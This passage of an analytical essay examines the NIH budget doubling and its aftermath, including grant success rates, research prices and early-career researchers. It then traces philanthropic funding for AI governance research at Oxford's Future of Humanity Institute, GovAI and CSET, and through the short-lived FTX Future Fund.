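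Goolsbee's further claim, that federal money crowds out private research by making scientists more expensive for everyone, is more contested. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, surveyed more than 50 papers on whether public research money displaces private research and found that many contradicted one another. They attribute part of the confusion to studies that don't separate two effects. Government spending increases competition for scientists almost immediately, but the knowledge it produces may later make private research more worthwhile. They also ask whether crowding out is always bad, since companies racing for the same patent may duplicate one another's work, but they acknowledge there is little evidence that this happens on a large scale.

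### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Goolsbee's study concerns the cost of having more scientists at work. A funder may also want existing scientists to change topics, and Myers used the topics that the NIH advertises to estimate what that costs. The data cover NIH grants from 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Myers measured how far an advertised topic was from a scientist's usual work by checking how much of the wording of the NIH's stated objectives had already appeared in the abstracts of that scientist's papers.

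Scientists mostly apply for funding on topics close to their existing work, but more money draws applicants from further away. Myers modelled the decision to apply, including each scientist's expectations about how many rivals will enter, and calculated how much money offsets a given distance from a scientist's existing work.

In the 2018 version of the paper, moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes a move of this size as a "qualitatively small difference". The two funding figures imply that the scientist started with about $333,000 a year, close to the average new R01 grant in 2003.

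A laboratory spends an extra $1 million in grants on research into the new topic rather than adding it to the scientist's income, so the funder gets that research as well as a change of direction. In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers judged that directed and undirected research were about equally good value at current levels. The version published in 2020 gave a slightly more favourable view of directed research.

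The method can miss similarities between scientists who describe similar work in different words. But it is quite hard to game, because it relies on what people had published before the NIH advertised the topic. A more important limitation is that most of the data come from the lean years after 2003, when scientists short of money had more reason to stray from their usual subjects. During the boom they could get a larger grant for what they were already doing, so moving them to new subjects may have cost even more.

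This matters for the doubling because invited projects were a growing share of what the NIH funded. It also matters for any attempt to turn established scientists into AI governance researchers. Moving a virologist into policy on AI and biological weapons is a much bigger step than anything Myers studied, and a grant of the usual size would probably attract only the few who already wanted to go.

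### How much went into higher prices

The research price index is the firmest evidence of how much of the increase went to higher prices. If research prices had risen only as fast as consumer prices, the doubling would have bought 76% more people, supplies and equipment. It bought 66% more, so by this measure the faster rise in research prices took up about an eighth of the real gain.

The doubling may have caused little of even that eighth. Over the five years, research prices rose about 1.2% a year faster than consumer prices. In Stephan's figures for 2000 to 2007, research prices rose 29% and consumer prices 20%, a gap of about 1% a year, though four of those years came after the budget stopped growing. If the doubling had been pushing research prices up strongly, the gap should have narrowed more when it ended.

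Lauer and colleagues take another, more ordinary explanation from the economist William Baumol. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in 1826, but their pay has to keep up with that of workers whose output has multiplied, or they will find other jobs. Research also depends heavily on skilled people's time, so its price tends to rise faster than the price of goods, whatever Congress does.

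Goolsbee's estimates would have predicted a larger rise in pay. The NIH budget grew by a little under 60% as a share of the economy. If biomedical pay had responded as physicists' pay did in the 1980s, it would have risen by about 30%. If pay makes up two-thirds of the research price index and everything else in the index rose with consumer prices, pay rose only about 9% faster than consumer prices. The comparison is crude, because drug companies also employ biologists and so the NIH's budget was only part of the demand for them, but it suggests that biomedical researchers were easier to find than defence physicists.

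The index may miss some of the rise in pay. The NIH limits how much of a scientist's salary a grant can cover, and universities that pay more must fund the rest themselves. Lauer and colleagues think tighter limits are probably why research prices stopped rising faster than general inflation after 2012, which suggests the limits can hold the index down.

The costs that universities moved onto grants are harder to measure, but the grant figures put rough limits on them. Spending on research grants rose 88% in cash and about 57% after research inflation, while the number of grants rose 37%. If the real growth in grant size only covered costs that universities would otherwise have paid, the NIH still funded 37% more grants. If all of that growth bought research, the NIH got 57% more research. Even the lower figure could be too high, since a scientist who won a second grant did not gain more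 working hours. Payroll records might show how much research the larger grants bought, but Lauer and colleagues, who worked inside the NIH with its own files, had no comprehensive figures on what the grants paid people.

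## After 2003: what the NIH doubling produced and what happened when growth stopped

There is little sign that American biomedical scientists published noticeably more within a few years of the doubling, as they should have if it bought between 37% and 57% more research. Frederick Sachs counted the biomedical papers from American laboratories in 2007 and found that the number had grown steadily since 1999, much as it had before. Biology and medicine also did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although they took a growing share of the country's money for basic research. Freeman and Van Reenen report both findings.

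These counts are a weak test of what the doubling produced. A grant awarded in 2003 could still produce papers in 2008, after Sachs had finished counting. Journals print a limited number of articles, so better research may push out weaker papers without raising the total. Freeman and Van Reenen say that most scientists in the field thought the doubling had sped up discovery, and concede that they cannot rule this out.

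### Applicants who just won and just missed

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) instead compared individual scientists, using every application for an R01 or an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. The NIH mostly funds applications in order of their scores, so the chance of funding drops sharply at a cutoff. Scientists just above and just below the cutoff are similar, so any later gap in their output probably comes from the grant. Because NIH officials sometimes fund applications out of order, Jacob and Lefgren used only the differences in funding that the scores predicted.

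The average R01 in Jacob and Lefgren's sample was worth $1.7 million. Winning one led to about 1.2 extra papers over the next five years, and roughly twice that over ten. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in five years anyway, so they put the gain at 7%. Over ten years, the NIH spent roughly $700,000 for each extra paper.

That figure understates the grants' effect, because most rejected applicants found other money. In the study, 83% of papers named at least one funder, and papers by rejected applicants were no less likely to do so. Rejected applicants could also revise and resubmit their proposals. The study therefore measures what a scientist loses by missing one grant while everyone else's funding stays the same. It doesn't measure the effect of a cut across a whole field, which co-authors' grants couldn't make up for as they can for a single project.

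The fellowships had a larger effect. Winning one raised a young scientist's output over five years from 4.6 papers to about 5.3. Jacob and Lefgren call this roughly 20%, although those figures imply about 15%. Fellows were also 23% more likely to publish at least five papers. In 2003 a fellowship paid up to $50,000 a year for at most three years, plus a payment to the host institution, so over five years each extra paper cost several times less than with an R01. Fellowships probably had more effect because a new postdoc has few other sources of money, whereas an established scientist has several.

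### Postdocs during the doubling

Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, studied postdocs during the doubling. They used a national survey of people with doctorates from 1995, before the increase, and from 2001 and 2003. They compared the change among biomedical postdocs with the change among postdocs in other sciences, who got much less of the new money. This removes trends that affected all postdocs, such as the state of the wider job market.

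Biomedical postdocs had been in their current posts almost six months longer than the others. The number of papers and conference talks per person did not change significantly. American citizens stayed about eight months longer but did not publish more. Permanent residents published 44% more, but the sample included only 492 of them, and splitting a sample several ways can easily make one group stand out by chance.

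Even if output per person doesn't change, a field with 18% more postdocs gets 18% more papers from them. But the number of postdocs also grows when they stay longer, even if no more people enter. The average postdoc in the survey had been in post for about 27 months, and in biomedicine the average rose by about four months, so longer stays alone could have raised the headcount by roughly 15%.

The survey seems to have covered only people with American doctorates, which is a serious gap because so many of the new postdocs came from abroad. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, American universities could not produce new doctorates quickly enough to fill the posts. If the foreign recruits were unusually productive, Hur and colleagues would have missed it. The survey also asked about papers from the previous five years, so the 2001 answers covered some work from before the doubling.

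Together, the three studies make a large jump in output unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. Sampat calls the effects of the doubling "mixed" and recommends that Congress pair any future funding increase with experiments and evaluation, which would make its effects easier to measure.

### Fewer new grants after 2003

The NIH budget rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stayed flat in 2006 and 2007. Research prices kept rising, so by 2007 the budget bought about 11% less than at its peak. Elias Zerhouni, the NIH's director, said people had not expected its budget to "go below inflation" even in the worst case.

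The table combines Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and experienced applicants. It counts people, not applications.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People applying for R01-type grants | 17,139 | 20,027 | 22,946 |
| People receiving one | 5,905 | 6,923 | 5,704 |
| Share of applicants who succeeded | 34% | 35% | 25% |
| Share of first-time applicants who succeeded | 24% | 23% | 17% |
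| All NIH research grants | 33,703 | 46,081 | 46,797 |

Fewer people won a grant in 2006 than in 1998, before the doubling began. Yet the NIH was paying for 39% more research grants in 2006, presumably because that count (the last row) includes grants awarded in earlier years. The system stayed larger, but it became much harder to enter or stay in.

The success rate for new R01 applications fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006, as awards fell by 20% and applications rose by 18%. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the rate would have been 19%, so fewer awards account for about five of the eight points lost and extra applications for the other three.

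Scientists applied more often when the NIH had fewer grants to give. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model in which a scientist wants one grant and can submit one or two proposals. Suppose a grant is worth eight times the effort of writing a proposal. For a star scientist with a 90% chance of success, a second proposal matters only if the first fails, which happens 10% of the time. Its expected value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72 times the effort of writing it, so it isn't worth writing. If scarcer awards lower the star's chance to 80%, the expected value rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 8 = 1.28 times the effort, and the second proposal becomes worthwhile. A cut in awards therefore makes good scientists write more proposals, which also creates more work for reviewers.

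Successful applicants had to resubmit their proposals more often. The share of new awards that went to first submissions fell from 51% in 2003 to 28% in 2007, and each revision could delay a project by perhaps a year. Robert Siliciano, an infectious disease expert at Johns Hopkins University, told a Senate panel in 2007 that he spent about 60% of his time on applications, up from 30%. He was asking for more money, so this may be an extreme case.

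Still, the increase probably came mainly from more people applying, rather than from repeated applications. Between 2003 and 2006 the number of people applying each year rose by 15% and the number of applications by 18%, so the rise in applicants accounts for about four-fifths of the growth. Some of the extra applicants were people the NIH had turned down a year earlier, since people are counted again each year they apply. But many were new, and they had often entered the field because of the doubling.

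### What happened to young researchers

During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology rose by 18% and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%, a smaller gap than accounts of the doubling often imply. The career bottleneck already existed, as the number of postdocs per tenured professor in the life sciences had risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected only 20% to 30% of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s to get academic research posts.

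Even people whose timing was good struggled to find permanent academic jobs. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who won NIH fellowships between 1992 and 1994 and so looked for jobs during the boom. Medical schools had 48% more faculty with doctorates in 2004 than in 1993, yet more of the fellows ended up in industry than in tenured research posts. Industry research is useful, and biotechnology was growing, but a field with no such industry would have left more of them without research jobs.

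The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. According to The Scientist, Michael Levitt, a structural biologist at Stanford University, partly blames the rise on the sudden jump in the budget, because the NIH could not save the money for later years. But the rise began long before 1998, and Freeman and Van Reenen do not attribute it to the doubling. They criticize the NIH for missing a rare chance to reverse it. The age has since stopped rising, and the median has been 42 or 43 every year since 2021, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

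The doubling did bring in young people, but they took a long time to become independent scientists. Hur and colleagues note that doctoral programmes in biomedicine admitted 23% more students over the five years. A student who began a doctorate at 24 in 2002 would have turned 42 in 2020. The number of first-time applicants for R01-type grants rose from 6,161 in 1998 to 7,380 in 2003, and kept rising after the doubling ended, to 8,195 in 2005. The number who succeeded fell from 1,680 in 2003 to 1,354 in 2006. By 2003 there were many new postdocs but few new principal investigators, as Freeman and Van Reenen describe. In 2021, 2,477 people won a first R01-type grant, but the NIH counted more types of grant by then and its budget had been growing again for several years, so nobody can say how many of them the doubling produced.

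Some of the gains were temporary. Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, found that a long decline in the number of physicians entering research paused while the budget grew. By the time of the paper, physicians were winning no more first R01-type grants than 30 years earlier.

### Why hiring falls after a surge

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a model that economists first used for investment in machinery. Let K(t) be the number of scientists doing research in year t, I(t) the number who enter that year, and d the share who leave each year through retirement or a change of career. Then

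K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d)K(t−1).

To raise K quickly, a field has to take in far more people than it will need once it has reached its new size.

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers loses 5% of them each year and so hires 50 replacements. Its funders want it to have 1,500. The table compares adding all 500 in the first year with adding 100 a year for five years. Hiring figures include replacements for people who leave.

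| Year | Hired in a surge | Researchers | Hired gradually | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 75 | 1,500 | 155 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 75 | 1,500 | 160 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,500 | 165 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 75 | 1,500 | 170 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 75 | 1,500 | 75 | 1,500 |

If adjustment costs rise with the square of the number added, they are five times as high for the surge as for the gradual path (500² against 5 × 100²). Hiring under the surge also falls by 86% in the second year, even though nobody has cut the budget. Students who started training because they saw 550 vacancies will finish when there are 75. Hiring falls on the gradual path too, by 56% in the sixth year, but fewer people will have trained in the hope of a job.

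But the surge also provides more research time over the five years, 7,500 researcher-years against 6,500 on the gradual path. Whether that is worth the disruption depends on how much work is lost. Suppose the field loses x researcher-years to recruitment, supervision and mistakes when it adds 100 people in one year. The gradual path then loses 5x and the surge loses 25x. The surge still provides more research time if 20x is less than 1,000, which means that each recruit on the gradual path takes up less than half a year of somebody's time. That seems possible in some fields, particularly if the recruits are already trained, as RAND's were in 1946.

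Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge part of this in an endnote, which says that a sudden expansion would be best if most of the cost of growth were fixed, such as a building that costs the same however many people move in. They think this unlikely for a whole research system. They also leave out any benefit of having results sooner beyond ordinary discounting, and argue that rising disruption must eventually outweigh it. Their conclusion that gradual growth is better is reasonable for biomedicine, but it depends on how urgent the research is.

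### The surge or the freeze

The case for blaming the freeze is that most of the harm came after 2003. Success rates held steady during the doubling and fell only when growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen themselves write in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the big problem with a sharp acceleration comes "when it ends". The NIH had also grown faster before without a comparable crisis. Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a history of debates about the agency, records that the NIH budget rose from $81 million in 1955 to $959 million in 1965, about 28% a year. A government review in 1965 concluded emphatically that the public was getting its money's worth, though it raised concerns about the burden on the scientists who reviewed applications. But the NIH was tiny in 1955, and universities had plenty of room to expand.

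The case against the surge starts with the fact that nobody intended to continue it. If the NIH budget had kept growing 15% a year, it would have reached about $110 billion by 2013. Gomez Diaz points out that the biomedical workforce came to depend on growth that was never feasible.

New grants would have fallen even if the budget had kept up with inflation after the doubling ended. A hypothetical agency gives four-year grants, all of the same size. It starts with 100 running, 25 of which end each year, and its budget grows by 15% a year for five years. In the fifth year it can make about 66 new grants, using both the budget increase and the money freed by grants that end. In the sixth year the budget stops growing, so the agency can only replace the 42 or so grants that end, a fall of 36%. New R01s actually fell by 20% between 2003 and 2006, so the end of growth alone could explain the whole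 fall.

The loss to inflation probably explains why the trouble lasted. In the example, the number of new grants climbs back to 66 by the ninth year, as grants in the larger programme expire and are replaced. The NIH had no such recovery. American Action Forum notes that NIH funding, adjusted for inflation, fell until 2015, and Lauer and colleagues found that the number of investigators the NIH supported gradually fell over the same period.

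Gomez Diaz goes further and argues that the surge caused the freeze. He and two colleagues simulated the biomedical workforce with a model fitted to data from 1970 onwards. In the simulation, Congress raises the budget when it wants more discoveries, but a large increase uses up political support, so several lean years follow. Without the doubling, the simulated budget grows by about 8% a year and overtakes the actual one shortly after 2009. Total research hours are about the same as with the doubling, because there are fewer scientists but they spend less time writing grant applications.

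The result on research hours depends heavily on assumptions about how scientists divide their time. The modellers also assumed the link between the surge and the freeze. Nobody has measured how much political support the doubling used up, and the Bush administration had other reasons to hold down spending.

If the NIH's budget had kept growing from 1998 at the previous decade's pace, it would have caught up with the projected real budget around 2010. The doubling therefore gave biomedical science about ten years of extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen exaggerate when they write that the freeze had "largely" undone the increase, because in 2007 the NIH could still buy nearly 50% more research than in 1998.

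Success rates also fell at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most federal research at universities outside medicine, even though its funding had no sudden surge and no freeze as severe as the NIH's. Between 1997 and 2006, the total value of new NSF awards nearly doubled. The agency raised its average award by 72%, from $78,223 to $134,595, but made only 13% more awards. It hoped larger grants would reduce the time spent on proposals, but proposals rose by 58% and the share it funded fell from 30% to 21%. Some of the fall in NIH success rates therefore probably came from causes the two agencies shared, such as larger grants and a growing number of scientists.

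On balance, the surge was more to blame for the fall after 2003, and the freeze for the years without recovery. Universities also misjudged how long the growth would last. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* summarises a 2014 article by Bruce Alberts, former NIH director Harold Varmus and others, who traced the field's problems to a long-standing belief that funding would expand almost indefinitely. The doubling strengthened that belief.

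### Reserves, caps and support for the young

Freeman and Van Reenen want governments to choose a long-run level of research spending, as a share of the economy, and to move towards it smoothly. Since Congress sets budgets one year at a time, they also suggest adding a small payment to each grant, which the university would put into a stabilisation fund and use to support laboratories when growth slowed. They admit there is little evidence on how well this would work.

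Gomez Diaz tested a similar idea in a simulation where the NIH still received the doubled budget but increased the number of grants at a steady rate and saved the rest for lean years. Success rates stayed fairly stable and research per dollar rose. He also tried halving the share of students that each grant supported during the surge. Success rates improved modestly, but total research fell because fewer people were doing it. The reserve looks better on both counts, but the NIH must spend its budget within the year, so Congress would have to change the rules. A private foundation could set up such a reserve without that change.

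They also propose favouring younger scientists when two applications are equally good. A grant trains the scientist as well as paying for results, and a 35-year-old has more years left to use that training. Earlier independence would also make the career more attractive to students, who discount rewards twenty years away. Jacob and Lefgren's results give this some support, since fellowships changed young scientists' output much more than R01s changed established scientists' output. But Freeman and Van Reenen concede that older scientists might pass on what they learn to students more quickly, which would weaken the argument.

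### The fall in new grants in 2025

The NIH now gives priority to early-stage investigators, scientists within ten years of finishing their training who have not yet won a major grant. According to NIH (2026), 29.8% of them won an R01-type grant in 2023, 26.1% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. Across all career stages, the number of people who won such grants fell by 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, while the number of applicants rose by 8%. The priority may have partly protected early-stage investigators, since their awards fell by 20% while awards to older newcomers fell by 33%.

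The NIH attributes part of the fall to a new rule. From June 2025, it had to spend half of its remaining money for competitive research grants on awards paid in full at the start, instead of year by year. A grant of $500,000 a year for four years normally takes $500,000 from the current budget, but paid in full at the start it takes $2 million. The agency can therefore make far fewer awards at first, even with the same budget. The scientists who win these awards are more secure, because no later Congress can withhold the rest of their money.

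In principle this fall should reverse, because grants paid in full leave no bills for later years, but that would do little for someone whose postdoc ends in the meantime. Morgan, in *NIH Leadership Is Failing Early Career Researchers*, blames the agency's leaders for halting training programmes and for chaotic funding when universities had also frozen hiring. Young scientists in 2025 faced much the same squeeze as those of 2006, although no surge in funding had come before it.

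## 2005 to 2022: the first philanthropic money for AI governance research

The NIH doubling left American universities with more biomedical scientists than later budgets could support. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had nearly the opposite problem. It won a very large grant in 2018, partly for AI governance research, and closed six years later without having spent much of the money.

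The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the biggest questions about humanity's future, including what might end it. James Martin, who had made his fortune in computing, had just given Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for FHI's first three years. Bostrom could afford only three other researchers. One of them, Anders Sandberg, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". For example, the insurer Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers might all fail together because they relied on the same models of catastrophes. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but not a natural fit.

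Donors became more generous after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance. The table lists the institute's main sources of income, based on Sandberg's figures.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, which Martin funded | 2006 to 2014 | £2.5 million |
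| Amlin | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | mid-2010s | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3 million |

The first three rows add up to about £4.2 million over eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year. The 2018 grant offered about £4.4 million a year for three years.

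### Why Oxford could not spend it

Open Philanthropy had guarded against giving FHI more money than it could use. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes an initial commitment of £6 million, with the rest set aside for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* adds that it would pay the last part only if FHI could hire good people.

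FHI could not spend the money on higher pay either, because it had to pay new staff on Oxford's salary scales. It had to hire more people or leave the money unspent, and at first it hired. It had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, with desks in every possible corner. Plenty of people applied for its posts, but Sandberg says many had narrow interests and little wish to connect their work to other people's. In 2018 FHI started a two-year Research Scholars Programme to train its own researchers.

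FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, whose administrators had to process its hiring and grants. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account took 308 emails. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, though it sometimes allowed exceptions. In 2021 Open Philanthropy still offered another $3.1 million for training early-career researchers, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute*. By June 2022 FHI's staff numbers were back to their 2017 level. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

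*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's long article in Asterisk, reports both sides of the quarrel. Every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the faculty had meant to stifle FHI. Jan Kulveit had led a forecasting project early in the pandemic, and a philanthropic funder offered a grant to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

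But FHI's managers had also made enemies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run FHI's administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty once had to pay the monthly charges for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the request was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the scholars programme, resigned in a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

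This account includes little from Oxford's side, because the university gave Ough only a short general statement and the faculty's chair declined to comment. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the decision had nothing to do with a racist email he had written in 1996, which came to light in January 2023 and led to his suspension for several months. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional body in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, which is the best evidence that FHI's own conduct mattered. The best evidence against the faculty is that the freeze came more than two years before the email became public, while a large funder was still willing to pay.

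Sandberg blames both sides. He thinks FHI neglected university politics and kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. He also concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than large sums. That is probably good advice for a young institute, and FHI's years of insurance research support it. But from 2017 FHI had a sympathetic funder and a lot of freedom over what it studied. It lacked permission to hire, which no grant to FHI could provide.

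Most of the people FHI trained or employed kept working on the same questions. Toby Ord, one of its senior philosophers, moved to an AI governance programme at the Oxford Martin School. Others went to AI companies, government or new nonprofits. So some of the research capacity the donors had paid for outlasted the institute, but its scattered alumni cannot supervise newcomers together as FHI's staff did.

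### GovAI leaves the university

Dafoe's team had left by then. It started at Yale in 2016 as a research group on the global politics of AI, moved to FHI in 2017, and took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. It became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it became an independent nonprofit.

Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more specific reason. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had offered Dafoe a senior job, but Oxford would not let him combine it with his university appointment, on which GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended. GovAI had already been considering becoming a nonprofit because of the lower administrative costs, so the two explanations fit together fairly well. The rule on Dafoe's employment could have ended the centre, which was then only three years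 old.

When GovAI became independent of Oxford, Dafoe was to keep co-leading it while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that an employee of an AI company would be helping to direct research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest in a decision would stay out of it, and its website said it did not accept money from private companies. Dafoe is not among the five board members listed in GovAI's latest annual report.

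In its review of 2021, GovAI reported that it had raised $3.8 million and could now hire, raise money and start programmes much more freely. Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave the new nonprofit $2.5 million over two years. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of this total, but its true share was probably a little lower because the list leaves out some smaller donors.

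GovAI has since grown as large as FHI was at its peak. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including visiting researchers, up from about 30 a year earlier. Its spending grew faster, nearly doubling to $11.9 million that year. The total includes a larger fellowship programme and the cost of fitting out a new London office, which shows how much of a growing institute's budget can go on things other than permanent researchers. Open Philanthropy was still providing a large part of the money, including a single general support grant of $2.8 million recorded in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

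### CSET at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title of Georgetown's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, shows how ambitious the project was. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, less than two years after publishing his review of how fields grow.

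Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. The funder thought American security officials paid too much attention to staying ahead in technology, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and that good advisers might correct this. It also saw risks. The advice might be premature, since nobody understood the dangers of advanced AI very well, and the centre might provoke bad regulation by drawing attention to AI. Above all, the case depended on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. If he left, the funder would have to reconsider its support.

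CSET hired quickly. By August 2021, about two and a half years after the grant, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports, according to CSET. More than 70 student assistants had helped. The founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, a former military appeals judge, and Dewey Murdick, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself.

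RAND had also hired people the government had already trained, and it had grown faster. But RAND's recruits had all been looking for work at once, whereas CSET had to attract its senior people one by one. A second institute hiring the same kind of person in 2019 would have had fewer candidates.

Officials did use the work. White House reports, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence all cited it. The commission's citations are weaker evidence, because Matheny was a commissioner. Citations also show only that somebody read a report, and an official may cite one that supports a decision already made. Staff moves are probably better evidence of influence. By 2021 former CSET employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

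Matheny left for the White House that year and became head of RAND in 2022. With Murdick as director, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $38.9 million in August 2021, on top of $8 million in January, bringing its total support to about $102 million. By then the funder could judge CSET on its record, and Murdick told the student newspaper that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one a validation (The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). CSET survived the loss of its founder, which FHI never had to do, partly because Matheny had hired people senior enough to replace him.

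CSET had not found a second large donor. The Hewlett Foundation promised it $5 million over five years for research on AI and cybersecurity, about one-twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. Georgetown did not pay for the centre's running costs, so losing Open Philanthropy's support could have closed it, just as MacArthur's exit threatened nuclear institutes. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by telling CSET its income several years in advance. It also let researchers choose their topics without having to report to the funder every few months.

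The 2021 money was due to last until 2025, but CSET was still operating in 2026. Toner was its interim executive director at the start of that year, and in September it advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to run one of its main research areas.

Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, treats FHI's closure as a reason to keep AI governance research out of universities. His *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) proposes a separate institute of about fourteen resident scholars. It would cost $12 million a year, funded by an endowment that the donor could never take back. The endowment would need to be $240 million at a 5% return, or $300 million at 4%.

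CSET's history suggests that the case against universities is overstated. Georgetown's School of Foreign Service teaches international security, and its dean said CSET was doing exactly the work he thought critical. Oxford's philosophers had no comparable reason to want an institute full of biologists and computer scientists. Which department hosts an institute may matter more than whether the institute is part of a university or freestanding. Wallsten's argument for an endowment is stronger, since an endowment would protect an institute from the kind of dependence CSET had. But an endowment held by Oxford would not have let FHI hire anyone during the freeze.

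### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away most of his fortune, and in February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and was willing to give up to $1 billion. Only part of this was for AI governance, because the fund also supported work on pandemics, economic growth and several other areas.

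By the end of June the Fund had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, by its own count. MacArthur's peace and security programme took seven years in the 1980s to give away almost exactly the same amount, before adjusting for inflation. To handle the work with a tiny staff, the Fund chose grants in three ways. It held an open call, which drew about 1,700 applications. It gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets to spend on projects they thought promising, a method it called regranting. Its staff chose the largest grants themselves.

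Regranting was a clever answer to the shortage of people able to judge proposals. A specialist who already knows a young researcher's work can make a decision in a day, while a foundation might need months to learn enough to do so. The weakness was that all the money came from one man's company, even though a hundred people chose where it went. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Fund, had earlier investigated the 2018 FHI grant for Open Philanthropy. A regrantor might still have funded a proposal that Open Philanthropy had turned down, but the two largest funders shared many assumptions about what was worth funding.

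The funding boom reached FHI's staff, although the faculty's freeze limited what they could do with it. Ough writes that half the people in their building seemed to spend that summer travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. Ord was one of the few who hesitated to get involved.

FTX collapsed in November. Customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone. On 10 November the Fund's whole team resigned, saying it could no longer process grants and probably could not honour many of those it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

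Unlike the NIH's grantees, who kept the money they had won when the budget stopped growing, FTX's grantees could not count on theirs. Those who had hired an assistant or left a job because of a promised grant had to find the salary elsewhere. Those who had already been paid might have to return the money, because American bankruptcy law lets creditors recover some payments made in the two years before a company fails. The Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. Careful recipients stopped spending the money. Effective Ventures, the charity that contained the Centre for Effective Altruism and handled GovAI's finances at the time, agreed to pay back about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

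A small research institute could not check FTX's accounts, and professional investors had missed the fraud too, but recipients could control how they used the money. An institute that spent an FTX grant on a conference lost less than one that used it to pay three new salaries. This is awkward for field-building, because the field most needed lasting posts, and those are the worst thing to fund with money that may stop.

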